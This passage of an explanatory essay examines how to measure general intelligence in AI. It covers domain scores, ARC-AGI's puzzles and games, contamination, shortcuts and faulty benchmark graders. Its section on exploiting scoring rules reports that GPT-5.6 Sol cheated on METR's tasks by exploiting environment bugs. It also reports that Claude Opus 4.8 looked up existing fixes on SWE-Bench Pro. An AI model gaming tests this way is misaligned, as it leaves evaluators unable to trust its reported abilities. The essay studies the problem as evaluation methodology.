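| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These totals are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how close any later system is to general intelligence. The definition could still apply to newer models, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify abilities and sample tasks instead of a fixed dataset. Testers may use whatever evaluations are best at the time. This makes the score harder for builders to target, but two teams could choose different tests, mark them differently and give the same system different scores.

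Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the domains equally, so speed counts as much as reasoning. They wanted to reward breadth and did not derive the weights from data about how much each ability matters. If speed counted for 5 points and reasoning for 15, GPT-5 would lose 1.5 points for speed and gain 3.5 for reasoning, raising its total to 59 without any change in the model. This effect is much smaller than a hostile reference machine can produce, because every domain's weight is visible and no domain has nearly all the weight.

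### What an average can hide

GPT-5 scored 57 points in total but none for storing long-term memories. To score in this domain, a system must, for example, remember a user's corrections and apply them later without a reminder. A person who could not do that would struggle in almost any job, even if they were excellent at mathematics.

A system that scores 56.7 per cent in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 63 per cent in nine and zero in the tenth. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 56.7 per cent for the first system and zero for the second. High scores in some domains can make up for a low score in another when the scores are added, but they can't make up for a zero when the scores are multiplied.

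Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean for this reason, and proposes a family of averages in its place. If s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, then:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the score in the weakest domain. Fourati calculates the average for every p between −1 and 1 and takes the mean of the results.

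On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24. In the example above, the system with even scores would still score 56.7, and the one with a gap would score below 25. Fourati also applied the method to 17 benchmarks for newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and again found weaknesses that the arithmetic mean hid.

The results depend on how the method treats zeros. Half the range of p is negative, and zero can't be raised to a negative power, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, but with this replacement he reports 16. If the replacement were a hundred times smaller, the mean would fall to about 10. The final score of 24 is less sensitive because it averages over many values of p, but it still depends partly on the replacement value, which is unrelated to GPT-5.

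Fourati points out that his scores are close to the models' results on two difficult reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored roughly 6 per cent on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support for his scores, because there is no reason why a percentage of puzzles solved should equal an average over cognitive domains, and with only two models the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

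Multiplying scores can also be too harsh. A person who has been blind from birth might score zero for visual processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Whether a gap rules out general intelligence depends on which ability is missing and whether other abilities can compensate for it, and neither kind of average includes that information.

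The dispute matters less for deciding whether a project has succeeded than for measuring how far it has left to go. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100, which no system can reach with a gap in any domain, whichever average the tester uses. Lower scores are easier to misread. A score of 57 does not mean that the project is 57 per cent complete, and 90 is not necessarily close enough, since a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything new.

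### A profile instead of a score

In Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose reporting a system's results separately for ten "cognitive faculties" rather than combining them. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want testers to measure it separately.

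Under one proposal, testers give the system a range of unseen tasks for each faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The system might score in the 80th percentile for reasoning but the 5th for learning, which would make its weakness in learning obvious.

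The percentiles are also easier to interpret, because they show how a system compares with people. A builder cannot tell from an AGI score of 57 points how many people would have scored lower, and Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. But percentiles stop being informative at the top, because a system slightly better than everyone in the sample would have the same percentile as one a thousand times better.

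Scoring each faculty separately still involves some averaging. Testers have to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty, and a good score for memory might hide an inability to remember where something was. Burnell and colleagues also want each result to include an estimate of its uncertainty, partly because a generative system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

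The framework is still mostly a plan, and the paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for the five faculties that existing benchmarks covered worst, including metacognition and executive functions.

A team using a profile still has to decide which profile would count as success. The obvious choice is one above the human median in all ten faculties, but this is a strict standard. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty, but if the ten were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above it in all of them. The real proportion should be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but still well below half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard while being at least as capable overall as most of the people in the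 sample.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

A single score works reasonably well for people because someone who has one ability usually has others. The medical licensing exam relies on this. If the same were true of AI systems, a builder could test a few abilities and infer the rest.

GPT-5's profile is a reason to doubt that inference. It scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work showing that relatively simple programs can score well on IQ tests. From this and their own results, they concluded that a test may be valid for comparing people with each other, or machines with each other, and still fail to place both on the same scale.

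Abilities might still be correlated across machines. GPT-5 equalled or beat GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, as one would expect if better models tended to be better at everything. But two models are far too few to establish a general factor, and even a larger sample could be misleading. Models from the same company often share designs and training data, so a hundred of them are not a hundred independent observations. Newer models also tend to have more computing power and training data, which can raise many scores at once even if the abilities do not depend on one another.

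Even a strong general factor among models would not guarantee that any of them had balanced abilities. A correlation shows only that models with more of one ability tend to have more of another. If every model in the sample scores zero for storing memories, that domain has no correlation with any other, and a factor analysis of the other nine domains would not reveal the problem. The same limit applies to indices that combine many benchmark results into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They may rank models correctly without revealing that all the models lack a particular ability.

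The correlations could also change as builders change their methods. Suppose that existing models with high mathematics scores have always been good at planning too. A team then trains its next model intensively on mathematics problems, and its mathematics score rises. The old correlation is no longer a reason to expect better planning, because the earlier models were not trained this way.

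## Should a test measure what a system can do or how quickly it learns?

Some researchers think a test of general intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how well it does what it has already learned. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI. AI systems did badly on each version at first but later did well.

### Buying skill

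In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill is good evidence of intelligence only in people, who have to learn a game such as chess before they can play it well. He described two ways a builder can make a machine skilled even if it has little ability to handle anything new.

Developers can make a system better at a task without making it learn faster. One way is to supply prior knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will get the puzzle right every time, but the engineer did all the thinking. The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response, and deals with a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough entries it could master the game but would still be useless at any other.

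His real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. His formula for a system that has to reach a set level of skill is:

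I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving task T, and ω is the value that the tester places on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, the sequence of situations and feedback from which the system learns, and Pr(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.
- P is the system's priors, the share of the solution that it already contained before it started learning.
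- E is its experience, the relevant new information that it received while learning, again relative to the length of the solution.
- GD is the generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the system's initial knowledge nor the simplest program that handles the training examples supplies.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, so a test of skill would rate them equally. Their learning-efficiency scores can still differ, even with ω and θ both set to 1 and only one possible curriculum. System A began with 10 per cent of the solution, received another 40 per cent as experience and worked out the remaining 50 per cent, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. System B began with 60 per cent, received 20 per cent as experience and worked out the remaining 20 per cent, so it scores 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25.

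Legg and Hutter's formula rewards agents for assuming that the simplest rule is right, and Chollet thinks this can be a mistake. In one of his examples, a system learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The very short rule "only positive numbers are true" fits both. If the next number is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would succeed. A system that keeps only what it needed in the past may therefore be badly prepared for something new.

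Chollet measures all these shares with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate his score exactly either. When solutions are long, the choice of reference machine should affect his score less than it affects Legg and Hutter's, because the lengths appear in ratios instead of exponents. He also rejects their aim of putting every possible intelligence on one absolute scale, and wants testers to use tasks that matter to people.

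### A score and its rate of change

Wang makes a similar distinction more simply. He writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving score at time t and S′(t) for the rate at which the score is changing. He would call the score "skill" and reserve "intelligence" for something closer to the rate.

Two hypothetical systems process insurance claims. System A's builder trained it on millions of old claims before delivery. System B arrived with little knowledge and learned on the job. After day 10, the insurer introduces a new type of policy and tests both systems on claims under it.

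| | Day 0 | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 11, new policy | Day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| System B | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 84 |

A tester who measured A and B only on day 10 would find identical scores. But over the previous ten days B had gained six points a day and A had gained none, which is why B recovered from the change and A did not.

Wang argues that a tester can infer something about how quickly a person learns from a single score, because everyone starts from roughly the same place. The original IQ, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age, was based on the same idea. Computer systems have no common starting point, so a tester who knows only a system's score on day 10 cannot estimate how quickly it learns.

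The rate still depends on what the tester counts. System B's ten days look less impressive if it practised on a million claims a day while a new clerk needed 50. Chollet therefore counts the information a system receives rather than the time it takes. He also recommends comparing how much experience systems need to reach the same level of skill, because improving from 20 points to 26 may be much easier than improving from 90 to 96.

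### From puzzles to games

Chollet published his definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. In one task, the rule is to extend a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle and then make it bounce off. The test-taker then receives a new input grid and has to choose the size of the output grid and draw all of it. The original rules allowed three attempts and gave no credit for a partly correct grid.

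The design follows from the definition, so the test provides only a handful of examples to limit experience. To limit priors, the tasks use no language or school knowledge, only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Every task is different and the official test set is secret, so developers cannot solve the tasks themselves and program in the answers.

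This didn't work as well as Chollet had hoped. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported that the entries in the 2020 competition had between them solved 49 per cent of the secret tasks, mostly by trying enormous numbers of possible programs. Organisers had also used the same 100 secret tasks in four competitions and given out about 10,000 scores, which could have helped teams tune their systems to those tasks. The ARC-AGI-2 test has the same format, but its tasks often combine several rules. In one, the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.

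ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it on 25 March 2026. The foundation's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later, harder levels. The foundation reports official scores only on secret games, and to show why, it published a program that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human moves.

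### Counting moves

To find out how people perform, the foundation paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

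The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, and a typical person might not solve them all. ARC-AGI-2 had a similar rule, and the people who took it solved 66 per cent of the items they attempted.

The score for a level compares the system's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed the level by how few actions they needed and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. When the system needs at least as many actions as the baseline, its score for the level is:

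S = (h / a)²

If h is 20 and the system takes 50 actions, its score is (20/50)², or 16 per cent. A system that beats the baseline gets a small, capped bonus.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which total 15. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels, took twice as many actions on the fourth and failed the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47 per cent. The final score is the average over all the games.

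The foundation squares the ratio to separate systems that are nearly as efficient as people from those that complete levels by trial and error. It also stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. A system that completed every level just within that limit would score only 4 per cent, so a system with a very low score may still have solved many levels.

Of the resources a system uses, only its actions affect the score, so it can calculate for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of $26,098 for one run on the 55 semi-private games, or about $475 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score also measures experience during the game but leaves out what the system learned beforehand, which Chollet counts among its "priors". This assumes that nobody could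 have prepared for these games.

### How long each version lasted

| Version | Released | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020) | 88% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (at release) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems the longest. Chollet and colleagues report that the best scores were still around 34 per cent in early 2024, even though language models had grown more than 10,000-fold in scale since 2020. Scores then rose quickly when systems began to use more computation on each task during the test. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model reached 88 per cent, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task.

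ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, about 14 months after the best score was 3.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness less than six months after the test was released. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed four newer models at between 97 and 100 per cent. Those scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7 per cent, because the same list gives GPT-6 99.95 per cent, which is close to what Astra scored with a more helpful harness.

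Such rapid progress could mean that systems have become much better at learning, or that builders have trained them on similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* offers some evidence that such training contributed to progress on the first two versions. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the colours used in ARC tasks, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so ARC data must have been well represented in its training. ARC Prize also explains that a builder could get a high score without ever seeing the secret tasks by having a model invent similar tasks, checking its solutions automatically and training it on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. It believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not.

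Results on different versions of ARC-AGI also suggest that some of the systems' skill was specific to one format. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent and 7.78 per cent. The comparison is not conclusive, because ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration, which the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not, and OpenAI attributed much of GPT-5.6's low score to the test settings.

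Astra's results contain better evidence of real learning. The secret games were deliberately made different from the public ones, so memorised moves would be of little use. With the more helpful harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more than people even when they won. Astra also kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording where objects were and what each control did. A system that had only stored responses to familiar situations could hardly have done this in unfamiliar games.

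Still, practice on thousands of invented games could teach a system useful habits, such as testing every control first and watching what moves. These habits would be a real ability and would transfer to new games, but they might not help with learning a new language or trade. Both explanations are probably partly right, but outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from such practice.

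A score from the day a test is released is easier to interpret, because developers have had little chance to train for it. The best model scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when developers had seen only a small preview. A comparable test of Astra would need a new format released after its training ended. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

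### Are the tasks too visual?

Wang agrees with Chollet that tests should measure learning, but he thinks ARC is a poor choice because it is "completely focused on vision". His own system, NARS, might learn well from statements but still fail ARC because it cannot pick out shapes. He thinks it is pointless to test a robot on human problems if its senses are very different from a human's.

Wang wrote about the original puzzles, but the objection also applies to the games. People see a picture, while a language model may receive the same screen as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) has the subtitle *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*. The team that won a mid-2026 competition prize gave its model a rendered image, the raw grid and a tool for zooming in. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team attributed its gains to using images as well as text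 and to better underlying models.

The foundation disagrees that perception is the main obstacle. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored zero on its own and 97.1 per cent with a hand-built harness, with the screens in the same format both times. But the harness may also have made perception easier, because it let the model write programs to search and transform what it had seen. A low ARC score may therefore mean either that the system is slow to learn or that it has trouble seeing the board.

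### When skill is the better measure

Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure if the builder wants a system only for one specified task. A hospital buying a machine to read X-rays should test how well it reads them, and patients have little reason to care how many images it needed in training. The standard in OpenAI's charter is likewise whether systems outperform people at work, regardless of how they learned to do it.

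Someone who wants useful work might object more strongly that Chollet's formula penalises knowledge. A system that arrived able to do every job in the hospital would score poorly, because it would have almost nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that our intuitive idea of intelligence can be wholly reduced to it.

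For a builder of AGI, the answer depends partly on how much of the system's work anyone can list in advance. A test of current skills will not show whether the system needs another huge dataset for each new job. Wang recommends measuring current skills and learning speed separately, which seems right, since customers need a system that is useful today and the builder needs to know what will happen when the work changes.

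Chollet suggests a way to measure how quickly a system learns using an ordinary test of skill. After a team has trained its system on a game, an independent arbiter creates variants that neither the team nor the system has seen, and records how much practice the system needs to reach a set standard on each. An arbiter could do the same with office work by changing the rules of an accounting system, and could check a week later whether the AI still knew the new rules. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of retention, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for it.

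## How can a system pass a test without having the ability?

Practising on invented ARC puzzles can raise a system's score by more than it improves the ability the puzzles are supposed to measure. A system may also have memorised the answers, used a clue unrelated to the question, or found a way to get marks without doing the task. Sometimes the questions or the marking are wrong. A check for one of these problems often misses the others, so a team with a surprisingly good score may need several checks.

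### Contamination

If a test's questions and answers appear in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can reproduce an answer without working it out. This can happen without anyone cheating, because people quote and discuss popular benchmarks all over the internet.

*CoEval* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on contamination, in which researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 questions from a public science test. The model then scored 100 per cent on those questions, while GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, scored 84.5. On 100 new questions testing the same ability, the small model scored 74 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 81. Memorisation had added 26 points to the small model's score and put it ahead of GPT-4o-mini. But the small model still answered most of the new questions correctly, so contamination had exaggerated a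 real ability.

Contamination also affects models that nobody has deliberately trained this way. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in base models, which have not yet been trained to be useful assistants. Across 20 benchmarks, it found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for the leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a model might have been able to solve a question it had memorised.

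The answers to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified were especially likely to end up in training data, because its 500 problems come from real faults in open-source software and the original repairs are online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. These results show that the models had been exposed to the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

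The usual check for contamination is to compare scores on old questions with scores on new ones. This works only if the two sets are equally difficult, as *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, illustrates. It has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. The 28 models tested scored 68.3 per cent on the public questions and 72.0 per cent on the secret ones. This result does not rule out contamination, because the public questions could have been harder, and without contamination the scores on them could have been even lower. *AusClinBench* does not claim to have tested for contamination. It says this would need something like a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters placed in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files.

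Testers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by rewording the old questions and comparing the model's scores on the two versions. A question about trains could become one about ships, with different numbers but the same calculation. If the score falls sharply, the model probably relied on remembering the original. If it doesn't fall, the model may still have recognised the question because the rewording was too slight.

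### Shortcuts

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner asked him a question, and Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. Hans also often answered strangers correctly, so deliberate signalling by his owner could not explain his success. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that people watching Hans made tiny involuntary movements when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them. If the questioner didn't know the answer, or Hans couldn't see the questioner, he nearly always failed.

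Hans could read people's movements but could not do arithmetic. To expose this, Pfungst had to keep the sum the same and remove the cue. New sums would not have worked, because the questioner would have given away their answers just as easily.

Multiple-choice tests can contain similar clues. For example, the correct option may often be the longest because the question writer added qualifications to make it strictly true. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to look for these shortcuts, contamination, and badly written questions.

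*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) gives evidence of such clues in questions that no model could have memorised. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess missing answer options. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, as would be expected if they had memorised some of the older questions. They still guessed some of the new options correctly, and the researchers suspect that patterns in the questions helped. For instance, if three options were 10, 20 and 30, the fourth would be easy to guess.

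This does not prove that the models used such patterns to choose correct answers. To find out, a tester could rewrite the options so that the patterns point to wrong answers, and see whether the score falls.

Easy numbers in a mathematics question can also give a model a shortcut. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. A tester can check this by changing only the numbers in a problem.

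### Faulty questions and graders

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a program and a description of a bug in it, then writes a fix. An automatic grader runs hidden tests on the resulting program, and the model gets credit only if every test passes. The original programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9 per cent and progress had slowed. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4 per cent had faults in their tests or descriptions serious enough to make the problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

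In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The 59.4 per cent is a share of the problems that OpenAI picked out because they were difficult for its model, not of the whole benchmark. That is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the full 500. If nobody could solve those 82 from the description alone, a system that used only the description could score at most about 84 per cent, even if every other problem was sound.

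Faults like these mostly produce false negatives, but with contamination they can also produce false positives. A model that has memorised the required function's name passes, while one that is equally good at programming but has not seen the name fails. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information about the parameter from the software's release notes.

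OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro (Public Dataset)*, the benchmark's designers tried to prevent contamination by using private programs and open-source code whose licences they expected to keep it out of companies' training data. OpenAI found that contamination was much rarer. Within eight months, scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent.

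But OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test accepted only two.

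Some of the faults let bad work pass. In 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, the problem that human reviewers found most often was a test that covered too little of the requested feature, so a model could pass with an incomplete repair. The figure from the agent-assisted review was 4.1 per cent.

The top score is itself suspicious. A score of 80.3 per cent means passing about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the lower count of faults, and only 482 by the higher one. The best system must therefore have passed at least 56 faulty tasks, and perhaps more than 100. It may have passed some of these by guessing what unclear descriptions meant.

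A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable. This range is lower than OpenAI's, but it excludes tasks that were too easy to pass.

Mathematics tests can have this problem too, even though a numerical answer is either right or wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. By June, after a human review, the proportion had risen to 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

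An error in the answer key usually penalises systems that solve the problem correctly. It can also happen to reveal contamination. If a system gives the same unusual wrong answer as the key, it has either made the same mistake as the key's author or been exposed to the key.

Many benchmarks use another language model to grade long answers and proofs. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026) reports on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 mathematics problems that a mathematician checked by hand. As the problems became harder, a weak grader's mistakes could hide real differences between models. Human experts are not always certain about grades either. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best model got "six or seven" of ten research-level problems right.

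To catch faulty tests, someone has to examine the questions, the marking and a sample of the answers, including those that passed. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of such checks, including audit results, any hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score seems especially useful, because readers could see how much of a system's lead depended on doubtful questions.

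### Exploiting the scoring rule

A scoring rule is a substitute for what the tester wants. For example, a tester who wants working software may give a mark when certain checks pass. A system can then get the mark by making the checks pass without writing working software.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR calls it "cheating" when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

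The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | — |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can underestimate a model, because one that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model, and it gives a result far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure, since the longest take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

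GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that were most informative about its limits. Without those attempts, METR had too little evidence for a useful estimate, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

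The best check is to close the loophole and run the test again. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes how researchers at Cursor, which makes programming tools, did this with SWE-Bench Pro. They reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the existing fix in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. After they blocked access to each project's history and restricted internet use, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

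Blocking the model from looking up repairs lowered its score by only 14 points, although looked-up repairs had accounted for about 55 points if the 63 per cent applied to the whole test. The model apparently still solved most of those tasks, though it may have remembered some repairs or passed some faulty tests. A system that exploits a loophole may also have the ability, and testers cannot tell until they remove the loophole.

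Looking up a repair can be sensible, as it would be for a working programmer who found an existing solution online. The score is misleading only if the tester wants to know whether the system can solve a problem that nobody has solved yet. Even when the system has followed every rule, a builder can inflate its score by reporting the best of many runs, which can mislead the builder as easily as the customers.

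### Construct validity

A test with none of these faults may still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a system's score on logic puzzles may be weak evidence of how well it reasons about law or medicine.

Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark designers deal with this problem. They searched six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Nearly every paper had a weakness in the definition of the ability, the choice of tasks, the scoring or the conclusions.

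Of the papers, 78.2 per cent defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 32.4 per cent compared the results with a human baseline, and 16.0 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

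The percentages are less certain than they look, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. These limits do not affect its main finding much, since the weaknesses were so common.

Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability precisely, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks and acknowledge the limitations of any data they reuse. They also recommend that designers prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the mistakes that models make and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. If a test of reasoning also requires general knowledge, for example, designers can test that knowledge separately, so that a model does not lose marks for reasoning because it lacks information about a place in the question.

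They apply this advice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that its creators described as useful for testing "informal reasoning". To solve the problems, a model has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised scores, because models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. They are less sure how well a high score measures logical reasoning in general.

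In one study, GPT-4 seemed to outperform doctors at diagnosis, but in more detailed research, comparable models did far worse than doctors under realistic conditions (Science News, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). Both results could be accurate, because the tests required different things. Newer models may do better, but the only way to find out is to test them under realistic conditions too.

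### What a private, newly written test can rule out

If testers write their questions after a system's training has ended, and the builders have not seen them, the system cannot have memorised those questions. That rules out the simplest form of contamination, but the system may still have trained on something very similar.

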